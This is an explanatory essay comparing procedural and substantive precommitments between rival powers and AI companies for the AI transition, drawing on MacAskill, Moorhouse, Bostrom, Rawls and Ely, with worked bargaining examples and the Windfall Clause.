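# Procedural and substantive precommitments for the AI transition

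## Why agree on terms before advanced AI arrives

A precommitment is a step that someone takes now to make a later choice impossible or harder. Constitutions, treaties and long-term contracts work partly in this way. States and companies could use precommitments to prepare for the AI transition, the period in which AI systems come to do most of the work, research and planning that people do now. In a procedural precommitment, the parties agree on who will decide and by what rules, but leave the decision open. An example is a treaty under which member states vote on who may mine the asteroids. In a substantive precommitment, they agree on the outcome or on limits that it must respect, as in a treaty that gives each of ten members a tenth of the asteroids.

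The case for making either kind of precommitment early starts with speed. In an intelligence explosion, AI capability rises rapidly because AI systems do AI research, and each generation helps to build a better one. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. On the trends of early 2025, they expect AI research effort to keep growing at least 25-fold a year once it has matched the human total. They think it likely that a century's worth of technological progress would then happen in less than ten years. Human deliberation would not speed up to match. To illustrate the strain, they imagine the events after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's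 ultimatum.

Such forecasts extend trends that may slow, and the paper lists shortages of power, chips and data as possible causes. However, the argument for early agreement depends only on the technology changing faster than states can negotiate treaties about it.

Speed matters because a short lead could become permanent. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a way to gain one without war. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so a country or company that reached the solar system's resources first could come to dwarf all others without taking anything they already own. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia, which grew from a modest tsardom in the mid-1500s to an empire 50 times as large by 1900, partly through better military technology. Russia's power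 today still owes much to that territory.

Lock-in occurs when an arrangement becomes so durable that later people cannot realistically change it. The extreme case in the paper is the settlement of other stars, whose first division could last indefinitely if a settled star system is easy to defend. Inertia can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. For example, the last significant international agreement on outer space stood effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. An early agreement about AI might prevent a bad lock-in, but it might also become one if its terms are poor and nobody can revise them.

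### What makes a commitment bind

A promise becomes a precommitment when something other than the promiser's goodwill secures it. An enforcer can do this, such as a court that can seize the assets of a company in breach of contract. Where there is no enforcer, the threat of losses can partly serve the same purpose. A state that breaks a treaty may lose trade, allies, or a deposit that it left with a third party. A physical safeguard goes further by removing the option to breach. If the data centres and chip factories that an AI programme needs are spread across several countries, no one country can easily run the programme alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading such facilities across democratic countries to protect against extreme concentrations of power.

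Agreements between states have few enforcers. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that all major countries would probably prefer a world in which nobody develops biological weapons, yet an agreement to ban them is very hard to verify and enforce. An agreement about the AI transition faces the further difficulty that a power with a decisive strategic advantage has no court or coalition above it, and the trade it would lose by cheating may no longer matter to it. The agreement therefore has to take effect before one power has fully won, or rest on something the winner cannot easily undo.

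Some measures could make a promise to share power more credible. If international law plainly forbade one country to grab the resources of space for itself, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. AI might also make it possible to monitor compliance without exposing each side's secrets. If inspectors could verify that a rival's AI systems follow their published rules of conduct, each side could better judge how much it had to fear. Still, MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such a promise credible is "very challenging".

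### The timing argument

If the parties could solve this problem and write a binding agreement, they should sign it early because the incentive to sign may not last. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this point under the heading "Veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's phrase for choosing rules without knowing one's own place under them. Their example is a race between the United States and China to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A guarantee of 20% of power and resources after the race is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of controlling everything, because the first portion provides safety and prosperity and later portions add less. Both countries therefore gain by exchanging the gamble for the guarantee while either could still lose.

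After the race, the winner would get nothing in return for giving up a share, so it would have no selfish reason to agree. It might still share out of generosity or conviction, but the loser would then be relying on the winner's character. The same reasoning applies within a country. Virtually everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain such power, those people will do more to keep and extend it, and it will no longer be possible to restrain them by general consent.

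This argument assumes that extra resources lose value as they accumulate. A government that thought twice the resources exactly twice as good would gain nothing from insurance, and one that wanted supremacy for its own sake might prefer the gamble. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the reasoning to a clear leader as well as to evenly matched rivals. A power with an 80% chance of winning everything should much prefer a guaranteed 80% of so large a total, so a leader can still gain from a deal whose terms reflect its lead. Disagreement about the odds is a bigger problem. If two rivals each put their own chance of winning at 80%, each may hold out for most of the total, and there may be no division that both would accept. They could still agree if they feared losing strongly enough, though this isn't guaranteed.

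MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power should not wait for advanced AI, even if AI would be better than people at designing them. They accept that waiting makes sense for many other problems. For example, there is limited value in searching by hand for new drugs today if AI will soon do it much faster. But by the time AI can give better advice on sharing power, one party may already have won and no longer have a reason to listen. New treaties and institutions can also take years to negotiate, and superintelligence would not necessarily shorten that by much.

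The parties can agree early because they do not know who will win, but they also do not know what there will be to win or what problems will come with it. If the discoveries of the century after 1925 had come within ten years, many of the most important would have surprised even someone trying hard to predict them. Whatever terms A and B, the two powers in the example below, write down will likely fail to anticipate important developments too.

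### Two powers and 10,000 units

Suppose two powers, A and B, are developing advanced AI, and each has an even chance of winning the race. The winner gets 10,000 units of resources, which could stand for energy, raw materials or computing capacity. The loser has 1 unit, but need not be ruined. In the race for space that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, the losers may be as rich as before but unable to resist the winner. Suppose also, for now, that any agreement between A and B will bind.

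The simplest substantive precommitment is a fixed split, which the two powers could sign today. Whoever wins the race would hand over half, leaving each power with about 5,000 units. That is almost exactly what each would get on average from racing, but without the risk. How much it helps to avoid that risk depends on how quickly additional units lose their value.

Alternatively, they could sign an agreement that sets no shares, only a procedure for deciding them later. After the race, a council would divide the 10,000 units, A and B would have equal votes on it, and the winner would have to accept the result. This is a procedural precommitment, and proposals for an international convention that would meet as advanced AI arrives have the same basic form.

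Either agreement needs a trigger, the event or finding that brings a commitment into force. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest marking the start of an intelligence explosion as the point when AI systems have automated half of machine learning researchers' labour. A and B would have to agree in advance on who measures that and how.

The choice between the two agreements depends largely on two questions, the first of which is which kind still works when something unexpected happens. Most of the 10,000 units might prove unusable, a resource that nobody thought to list might prove more valuable than all of them, or some AI systems might turn out to have a moral claim to a share. The fixed split offers no guidance in such cases, whereas a council could consider them if it still functioned and its members could agree. But unexpected events can also undermine procedures. If AI systems gained political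 rights under a rule of one vote for each running copy, most of the power would go to whichever systems copied themselves fastest.

The two kinds also differ in how much they invite manipulation. If a council has 10,000 units to distribute, each power has reason to influence who sits on it, what they vote on and how they vote. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to make such manipulation much easier, because it could give any user more strategic skill than the best human teams, including skill at rigging rules and exploiting loopholes. A fixed split leaves fewer decisions to influence, though somebody still has to decide what qualifies as a unit and count the units.

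### The position in December 2026

No binding international agreement yet governs the development of the most advanced AI or the division of what it produces. The closest is a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page lists 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to the law journal eucrim. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed a treaty in July 2026 to establish an intergovernmental AI body headquartered in Shanghai.

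Political declarations have moved faster. On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by President Macron of France. The version in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies, including the United Kingdom, Japan, OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers promised to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training, and the signatories promised to share information on serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits and does not specify who would order a shutdown. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The absence of the United States and China matters most for the timing argument, which describes a race between them.

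On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested that countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). UN negotiations on autonomous weapons, which give a sense of the usual pace, ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

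Both kinds of precommitment already have advocates. At a Security Council meeting, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). The same week, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The ban would limit outcomes, and the oversight body would need rules about who decides. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that governments and companies have not reached consensus on the risks, the safeguards required or who should set them.

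## How to tell a rule about who decides from a rule about what happens

Real agreements usually mix terms about outcomes with terms about decisions, so the definitions need to apply to individual clauses. A clause is substantive if it fixes now which outcomes the parties will allow in each circumstance they foresee. The set of allowed outcomes can be very small or very large. An even split between A and B allows one division of the 10,000 units, while a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons allows everything except one kind of project.

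A clause is procedural if it fixes some part of how the parties will reach a decision but leaves the decision itself open. A complete procedure names the members, gives each a voting weight and sets how many votes a proposal needs. It also assigns control of the agenda, which is the power to choose which options go to a vote and in what order. It needs a default, which is what happens if the members reach no decision, and an amendment rule, which sets who may change the agreement and how. So far, the council that would divide the units between A and B has only members and equal votes.

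### A test for single clauses

A clause is substantive if an auditor could tell that someone had broken it from the circumstances and the final distribution of the 10,000 units alone. It is procedural if the auditor would also need a record of how people decided on that distribution, such as the minutes of the meetings.

Suppose B ends up with 3,000 units. This breaches the even split. It breaches the procedural agreement if A never convened the council, but not if B voted there for 3,000 units in exchange for a security guarantee. If A won the race and handed over 5,000 units without convening the council, it would break the procedural agreement but still produce the result that the even split requires.

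In *Toward a Representation-reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review* (1978), the American legal scholar John Hart Ely uses a similar marker to sort the clauses of the US Constitution. The Constitution forbids the government to punish a traitor's children for what the parent did. Ely counts this as substantive because no procedure, however fair, would make the punishment lawful. He compares a court that protects only the process to a referee, who intervenes when one team gains an unfair advantage, not when the wrong team scores.

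### Hard cases

A veto is procedural by this test, but its effect depends on the default. If A and B have one vote each and a proposal needs a majority, both must agree, so each has a veto. Suppose A has won the race. If the default is that each power keeps what it holds, A can reject every proposal and keep its 10,000 units. If the default is an even split, B can reject anything that gives it less than 5,000. The members, votes and threshold are the same in both versions, but B's position differs by about 5,000 units. A veto therefore protects whichever power prefers the default, and the default is a substantive term because an auditor who knew that the council had failed to decide could check the units against it.

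A duty to negotiate is also procedural. No division of the units can prove that A and B failed to negotiate, since they may have tried honestly and still disagreed. The states that agreed in November 2026 to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons took on roughly this kind of duty. Such a duty often has no threshold or stated default, so if the talks fail, each side keeps what it has, and the winner of the race would give up very little.

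A third difficulty arises when an agreement depends on a finding. Suppose the even split takes effect only after a panel of experts declares that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. OpenAI and its investor Microsoft agreed in 2025 to use a panel for a similar purpose. The split is substantive, but the panel clause is procedural because it settles who decides whether the split applies. An auditor who finds A holding all 10,000 units cannot call this a breach without knowing what the panel declared. Whoever controls the panel can delay the split.

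Whether a rule is procedural or substantive depends on what the parties mean by an outcome, so they must agree on that first. Suppose neither A nor B may ever lose its voting seat on the council. An auditor could detect a breach from the list of members, but not from the units alone. The right to a seat is procedural in an agreement about resources, but in an agreement about power it guarantees a share of power, which makes it as substantive as a guaranteed share of the asteroids. In the two-power case, the outcome is who holds the resources and what they may do with them, so the seat counts as procedural.

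### Shares that carry both income and votes

A share in a company usually gives its owner part of the profits and a vote, so it combines both kinds of commitment. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under rules set by a host government, probably the United States, with shares that people and governments around the world could buy. Rival powers could then gain from an American success that they might otherwise try to match or sabotage.

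Bostrom notes that the company could partly separate income from votes. In his illustration, each Class A share carries one vote, each Class B share 10 and each Class C share 1,000, and all three classes share in the profits. Anyone could buy Class A shares. The company might reserve the other classes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and allocate Class C to founders and other key parties. Any one country's holdings could be capped at, say, 20%.

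A party's share of the profit can differ widely from its share of the votes. Suppose a company has 100 shares with equal claims on profit. B and its citizens hold 20 Class A shares, other investors hold 79 Class A shares, and the founders hold one Class C share. If the company wins the 10,000 units and pays them all out, B receives 2,000. But B casts only 20 of the 1,099 votes, or just under 2%, while the founders' single share carries 1,000, or 91%. An auditor could tell from the payouts whether B had received its fifth, but not whether anyone had counted its votes. The company may also choose to reinvest the units and pay out nothing, and B has little influence over that decision.

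Bostrom prefers shares to a new international body partly because he thinks property law may bind the United States more firmly than a treaty. During the Second World War, the United States agreed with Britain to continue their atomic cooperation after the war, but Congress ended it by statute in 1946. A later statute can override even a ratified treaty and leave the other party without a remedy in American courts. By contrast, the Fifth Amendment requires due process and just compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue to enforce this. Bostrom acknowledges exceptions, including asset freezes during national security crises.

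Compensation protects income better than it protects votes, though. A government that bought out foreign shareholders at a fair price would leave them with their money but remove their say in how the company used AGI. Some of Bostrom's other suggestions protect control better. In one, several countries share a veto by holding cryptographic keys, and the company's data centres shut down unless enough of those countries keep sending signed messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six countries would have to stay silent to halt the data centres.

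The same distinction affects Bostrom's case that open investment is fairer than nationalisation. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone holds the same amount) to 1 (one person holds everything). He estimates that global share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. These rough figures measure ownership and would not describe control of a company with Class C shares. Bostrom says that income and votes should ideally both be widely distributed, but the model does not ensure this.

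### What kind of fairness a procedure can claim

Even if A and B both follow their agreement, one of them may say the result is unfair. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, first published in 1971) describes three ways a procedure can relate to a fair result.

Perfect procedural justice requires an independent standard for the right result and a procedure that is sure to reach it. Rawls's example is dividing a cake equally among several people. One person cuts it and takes the last piece, which gives them a reason to make the pieces equal. If A and B agreed that equal shares were fair, they could use a similar procedure, in which the winner sorts the 10,000 units into two lots and the loser chooses first. This works only if both can see all the units and judge their value. Rawls thinks such procedures are rare, if not impossible, in cases of much practical interest. Powers that already agree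 on equal shares could also write those shares into the treaty and use the cutting rule only to measure them.

Imperfect procedural justice also has an independent standard, but no procedure that always meets it. A criminal trial should convict the guilty and only the guilty, yet an honest and careful court can still convict an innocent person. The AGI panel would face the same problem if the parties had agreed on a definition of AGI. It could follow every rule and still declare AGI too early or too late, so the agreement would need some way to correct mistakes. Without a shared definition, there would be no independent standard for judging the panel's verdict, which would rest on the procedure alone.

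Rawls calls this last situation pure procedural justice and illustrates it with gambling. If people freely enter a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the final distribution of money is fair, whatever it is. A council with no agreed standard for dividing the units would have to claim this kind of fairness, which has two conditions. The first is that the members actually carry out the procedure. Almost any distribution could have resulted from fair bets, so that possibility alone doesn't make a distribution fair. Even if A's AI systems could predict the council's vote, A would not be entitled to skip the meeting and impose the predicted result.

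The second condition is that the background must be fair. After the race, A could impose its will in any negotiation, so B's consent would mean little unless something protected B from retaliation. The condition also weakens the argument that A may keep everything because the race was a fair gamble. The two powers had equal chances, but they never agreed to bet, and the rest of the world had no chance of winning.

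Rawls treats dividing a ready-made stock of goods as a separate problem, which he calls allocative justice. If the recipients did not produce the goods and have no prior claims to them, it is natural to divide them by needs and desires, or to maximize total satisfaction. Sunlight and asteroids fit this description fairly well. If the parties accepted one of those standards, the council would become an imperfect procedure, one that could reach the wrong answer. Before the AI transition, however, A and B do not know what their people will need, and much of the value may come from technology that one of them has yet to invent. A council could claim imperfect procedural justice when it establishes facts, and perhaps pure procedural justice when it chooses among divisions that both powers consider tolerable. Rawls allows that a pure procedure may make an outcome just, but only "so long as it is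 within a certain range".

### Whether any procedure is neutral

Someone has to choose a procedure before it can make any outcome fair, and critics doubt that anyone can choose neutrally. American constitutional lawyers argued over a version of this problem around 1980. American courts can strike down statutes, but several clauses of the Constitution are too vague to apply without some further standard. In a 1978 article written for the book that became *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), Ely argued that judges should intervene when the political process malfunctions, rather than fill the gap with values they consider fundamental.

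This can happen when those in power block the channels of political change to stay there, or when a majority systematically benefits itself at the expense of a minority whose support it does not need. If ten countries voted on how to use the asteroids, the winner of the AI race might rewrite the rules so that the others could never outvote it, or nine countries might repeatedly vote to share out whatever the tenth had received. Ely trusts judges to spot such failures because they are relatively outside politics. Doerfler and Moyn (2022) challenge his claim that courts guard the process better than legislatures do. A and B might also struggle to find any outsider that both would trust.

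Ely argues from history that the Constitution deals overwhelmingly with process, and that its few attempts to freeze substantive values have mostly failed. The original text protected slavery, which ended only after a civil war. A 1919 amendment prohibited alcohol and was repealed 14 years later. Of the 11 amendments made between 1913 and the time of his article, five extended the right to vote. The pattern is real, but it depends partly on how Ely classifies the clauses. He treats the guarantee of religious freedom, which has survived, as a clause that now mainly protects minorities from unequal treatment. He also cites the right to bear arms as a value that judges had removed from the Constitution through interpretation, but in 2008 the Supreme Court recognised it as an individual right.

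Laurence Tribe, another constitutional scholar, replied in *The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Constitutional Theories* (1980). He pointed out that deciding which minorities deserve protection already requires a judgement about values. Laws can burden Catholics, and they can burden pickpockets. A judge who objects only to the laws against Catholics needs a theory of which activities people have a right to pursue, and the political process cannot supply one. Extended to procedures in general, the argument has six steps:

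1. Every procedure must settle who takes part, how much each vote counts and which questions are open to decision.
2. The procedure cannot settle all of this itself, because a vote on who may vote already needs voters.
3. Whoever settles it must have a reason to prefer one arrangement, and that reason rests on a view of what people deserve.
4. Different arrangements lead predictably to different outcomes.
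5. To choose a procedure is therefore to take a side on values and, to some extent, on outcomes.
6. There is therefore no real difference between a procedural and a substantive commitment.

The fourth step draws more on the political scientist William Riker, who regarded rules as stored preferences about outcomes, than on Tribe. The first five steps are hard to reject. Suppose A has 300 million people and B has 1.2 billion. A council with one vote for each power gives B half the votes, while one vote for each person gives it 80%. There is a moral argument for each rule, and each power can see which rule favours it.

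The sixth step does not follow, because a procedure can favour one side and still be a procedure. Ely accepted that participation can be called a value, but he distinguished between protecting particular goods from the political process and protecting the way people make decisions about them. With 80% of the votes, B could still take 8,000 units, or settle for 5,000 to keep the peace. An auditor would need the minutes to know whether either result was legitimate.

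The argument is a stronger objection to claims of impartiality. Dorf suggests in *The Coherentism of Democracy and Distrust* (2005) that Ely's theory has lasted because his readers already valued representative democracy. Dorf thinks the Constitution's text would support a principle of limited government at least as readily. Two rival powers may not share such a starting point. If A is a democracy and B is not, A cannot expect B to accept a voting rule merely because democrats find it natural.

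The distinction therefore remains clear for a single clause but becomes one of degree for a whole agreement. It then depends on how many outcomes are still realistic, given the rules and what the members want. If both powers have a veto and each keeps what it holds by default, the council can in theory choose any division, but a selfish winner will leave it at 10,000 and 1. A third member with a casting vote would make many more divisions realistic. Substantive agreements can also leave more open than they appear to. If a panel has to count the units and accepts A's claim that half of them are military assets outside the treaty, B will receive 2,500 under a clause that promised it an even split.

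## Fixing the outcome in advance: shares and permitted uses

How much A and B would gain from an even split of 5,000 units each depends on how quickly extra units lose their value. The two-power case comes from Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), where Fin Moorhouse uses it to quantify the benefit. He has the United States and China each holding 10 units today, and he assumes that both care about the order of magnitude of their resources, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The utility of r units is log10(r), which is 0 for the loser's single unit, 4 for the winner's 10,000 and about 3.7 for 5,000.

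### What the guarantee is worth

At even odds, racing gives each power an expected utility of 2, halfway between 0 and 4. A guaranteed 100 units has the same utility, so each power would value it as much as the race (100 units is the race's certainty equivalent). The even split would give each power 50 times that amount.

The same reasoning works for any odds. If A wins with probability p, racing gives it an expected utility of 4p and a certainty equivalent of 10^(4p) units. B wins with probability 1 − p, so its certainty equivalent is 10^(4(1−p)) units. Both powers gain from any split that gives each more than its certainty equivalent. The surplus is 10,000 units minus the two certainty equivalents.

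| A's chance of winning | A's certainty equivalent | B's certainty equivalent | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

If the two powers are equally likely to win the race, both would prefer any split that gives each at least 1% of the total to racing. If A's chance of winning is 99%, A wants at least 91%. Both would prefer an even split to racing as long as A's chance is between about 8% and 92%. The model gives the range of splits both would accept, but not which one they would choose.

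It also makes overconfidence look less dangerous. If A and B each think they have an 80% chance of winning, each insists on at least 1,585 units, and an even split gives both far more than that. The even split fails only if at least one of them is more than about 92% sure of winning.

These results depend heavily on the utility function and on how badly the loser does. If the loser kept 100 units instead of 1, each power would value the race at 1,000. With the loser keeping 1 unit but a square-root utility, which Moorhouse uses in a simpler example, the figure would be about 2,550. A power that valued every unit equally would value the race at 5,000 and gain nothing from the split. But the model leaves out the damage a race might do along the way, which would make an agreement more attractive.

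### Why waiting costs both powers

The surplus is largest when the odds are even, and on average it shrinks as the race goes on. Moorhouse's proof starts from the fact that a good estimate already reflects any change its holder expects. If A and B expected A's chance to be 95% next year, they would put it at 95% now. News can move the estimate up or down, but the average change is zero.

Suppose A has a 90% chance of winning the race, and a coming test of its AI is equally likely to settle the race in A's favour or cut A's chance to 80%. The surplus is 6,016 today. After the test it will be either zero or 8,409, which averages about 4,200. The average is lower than today's surplus because the surplus falls more steeply as one side pulls ahead, so a ten-point rise in A's chance removes more than a ten-point fall adds.

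A might still want to wait. If the powers always divided the surplus equally, signing before the test would give A 6,989 units, while waiting would be worth about 7,610 to A and only 65 to B. B could offer A 7,700 units to sign at once and keep 2,300, leaving both better off than if they waited. As Moorhouse points out, the parties can use the surplus that delay would destroy to compensate the leader for not delaying.

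This reference's own calculation, using the same utilities, compares the even split with an agreement only to negotiate later. It assumes that A and B start at even odds and that news then moves A's chance of winning to 90% or 10%, with equal probability. They then divide the full 10,000 units in a binding deal. If they cannot agree, the race continues at the new odds. The deal follows Nash bargaining, a standard model in which the two sides choose the division that maximises the product of their gains in utility over having no deal.

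If the leader takes x units, that product is (log10(x) − 3.6) × (log10(10,000 − x) − 0.4). It is highest when the leader takes about 8,847 units, or 88%, and the other power gets 1,153. The leader can demand this much because it already expects to win and gains little from a deal. Before the news arrives, each power has an even chance of getting either amount. That gamble has a certainty equivalent of about 3,190 units, which is well below the 5,000 each could have had by signing an even split at the start, but far above 100, the value of waiting until the race is over if the winner then shares nothing.

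The size of the loss depends on the bargaining rule. If the powers divided the surplus equally after learning who was ahead, the leader would get 6,989 units, and the arrangement would be worth about 4,590 to each beforehand. But no rule can make delay better for both. They could agree today to the average of whatever divisions they would reach later, and a power that dislikes risk prefers that average to the gamble. This holds as long as all they learn by waiting is who is ahead. If they also learn what the units are good for, waiting has a value that the model leaves out.

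### Shares that depend on later discoveries

A substantive agreement can vary each party's share with the circumstances. Moorhouse describes two people, Annie and Bob, who will each have 100 units if the economy's resources expand greatly and 10 if they do not. The two cases are equally likely. Annie values every unit equally, while Bob has the same logarithmic utility as A and B. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units in the rich case, and she agrees to pay him 8 in the poor one. Her expected holding rises from 55 units to 66, and his certainty equivalent rises from about 32 to 35.5.

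People could make similar deals about moral questions. Ava might want resources mainly if extensive reflection by AI systems vindicates a particular moral theory, while Ben might value them equally either way. Ava could then give Ben some of her units in the world where the theory is not vindicated in exchange for his units in the world where it is. They would need to agree on a judge in advance. Moorhouse suggests an AI model they both trust, which would answer a question whose wording they had already agreed on.

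The law may limit such deals. If governments auctioned rights to sunlight or asteroids, people could stake money they already have and use their winnings to bid. But if governments gave the rights away, most future wealth would arrive as a windfall, and courts in most common-law countries generally won't enforce a promise to hand over income from a contract that doesn't yet exist.

### Who would enforce a split between great powers

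No court has authority over A and B. A reader commenting on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a newsletter summary of the paper, objected that powerful parties have often broken their deals in the past. Moorhouse agrees that sanctions and a damaged reputation would not be enough to prevent this.

His model gives some idea of what would. Suppose A holds 5,000 units under the split and considers seizing the rest. It would have 10,000 units if it succeeded and 1 if it failed, so it should try only if its chance of success is above about 92%, the same threshold above which it would have refused to sign. If failure left A with 2,500 units instead, any chance above 50% would be enough. An enforcement mechanism therefore has to make cheating unlikely to succeed and impose a heavy loss when it fails.

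One way to do this is for the powers to grow in step, keeping their resources and strategic strength in the agreed proportion and retaliating against each other's small violations. Moorhouse gives three conditions for this to work: each side can observe the other's strength, no single violation can be decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. The SALT and START treaties on American and Soviet nuclear weapons relied on satellites and inspections to meet the first condition. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty helped with the second by limiting defences, so that each side stayed vulnerable to retaliation. Similarly, A and B could each keep a way of disabling the other's AI projects. A power might still secretly develop the technology it needs to break away, since satellites can photograph missile silos but would reveal little about a better training algorithm.

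AI might also let a power bind itself. A could give an AI system the authority to retaliate against violations even when retaliation no longer served A's interests. Moorhouse compares this to "Dead Hand", a mechanism for mutually assured destruction, except that the AI system's responses would be proportionate to the offence. A could even install a system that would damage A if A broke the agreement. B would then have to verify that the system would do so, which is just as hard as verifying A's other promises.

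A more ambitious plan is for A and B to build a joint military force, run by AI systems that enforce the treaty and strong enough to deter both of them. In the past, each power would have had a strong incentive to seize control of such a force. Moorhouse thinks jointly designed AI systems could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. The plan depends on this, since anyone who found a hidden flaw could take over the force. The powers could instead merge some of their functions, as the early members of the European Union did with trade policy and competition regulation. If neither could run its AI programme without the other, cheating would be less likely to succeed. They could also sign a more modest agreement, such as one with an expiry date.

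Moorhouse is unsure whether any of this would work but is "more hopeful than not". He adds that the most promising mechanisms may seem too strange for leaders to rely on. An imperfect mechanism could still be worthwhile. If an even split had a 50% chance of holding and otherwise led back to a race at even odds, each power would value it at about 700 units, seven times the value of racing from the start. That calculation fails if one power slows down while its rival cheats in secret, because the power that slowed down no longer has an even chance in the race that follows.

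### The Windfall Clause

Companies are easier to bind because courts can enforce their contracts. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI developers commit to donating part of any profits too large to earn without a fundamental breakthrough in AI. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) published a full report under the same title.

What a company owes depends on its profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The provisional schedule works like income tax brackets. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. The small obligation in the 1% band lets signatories show that they mean to pay and tests the mechanism before much money is at stake.

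In the paper's example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion. It owes about $24 billion on the profit in the 1% band and $464 billion on the profit in the 20% band, for a total of $488 billion, or just under a tenth of its profit. If the company had a 1% chance of earning this much, and owed the same amount every year afterwards, the expected cost of the promise in 2019 would have been about $650 million. That is roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

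O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American law would allow directors to make this promise because courts judge a corporate decision by its expected cost when the directors made it. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. He eventually gained more than $5.3 billion from them, but they were reasonable pay at the time. As with A and B, the promise is affordable only while success is uncertain.

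Donating profits could also make the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to an earlier model in which companies develop AI faster if they take fewer precautions. In this model, a company takes more risks when it strongly dislikes a rival winning. If the winner must give part of the prize to causes that the losers also value, losing is less bad and every company can be more cautious.

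In the model, the winner's chance of avoiding disaster equals its lead in capability divided by its hostility, which is how bad it considers a rival's victory on a scale where 1 is as bad as a disaster. With a lead of 0.3 and the maximum hostility of 1, the chance is 30%. If the winner pledges half of the prize to causes that the companies value 80% as much as winning it themselves, the effective hostility falls to about 0.56 and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 54%.

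Bova and colleagues find that companies often gain by signing the clause, especially when the race is dangerous, and that they rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. To prevent free-riding, the clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed. However, they model the temptation to withdraw only during the race. A company that had already won might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

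The Windfall Clause has since influenced other kinds of proposals. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, began work on a Windfall Trust, a fund in which everyone on Earth would hold a share. The organisation now called the Windfall Trust also offers governments policy options, which it describes in *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*.

Most proposals in 2026 have involved company shares, which transfer value without waiting for record profits. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, suggested that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to an American public fund, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill for a one-time tax of 50% on the stock of the biggest AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half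 Ownership to Public* (2026).

Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of its November stock market debut (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). But AI companies have not settled who will choose the beneficiaries of such plans (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). Anthropic's plan therefore fixes how much it will give but not who will receive it. The proposed American funds also do little for other countries, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues saw payments across borders as a main advantage of their clause over taxation. If A's companies won the race and paid half of their stock into a fund for A's citizens, B would still have 1 unit.

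### Shares compared with lists of uses

A share settles who owns something but lets the owner decide how to use it, whereas a list of permitted or banned uses binds every owner everywhere. If A wants to mine its asteroids and B wants to leave its own untouched, a split lets both do as they wish, while a ban on mining overrules A. Moorhouse thinks this freedom is valuable because having even two different systems lets people compare results and lets each side concede what matters more to the other. A mistaken ban is also harder to discover than one owner's mistaken choice, since nobody is allowed to try the alternative.

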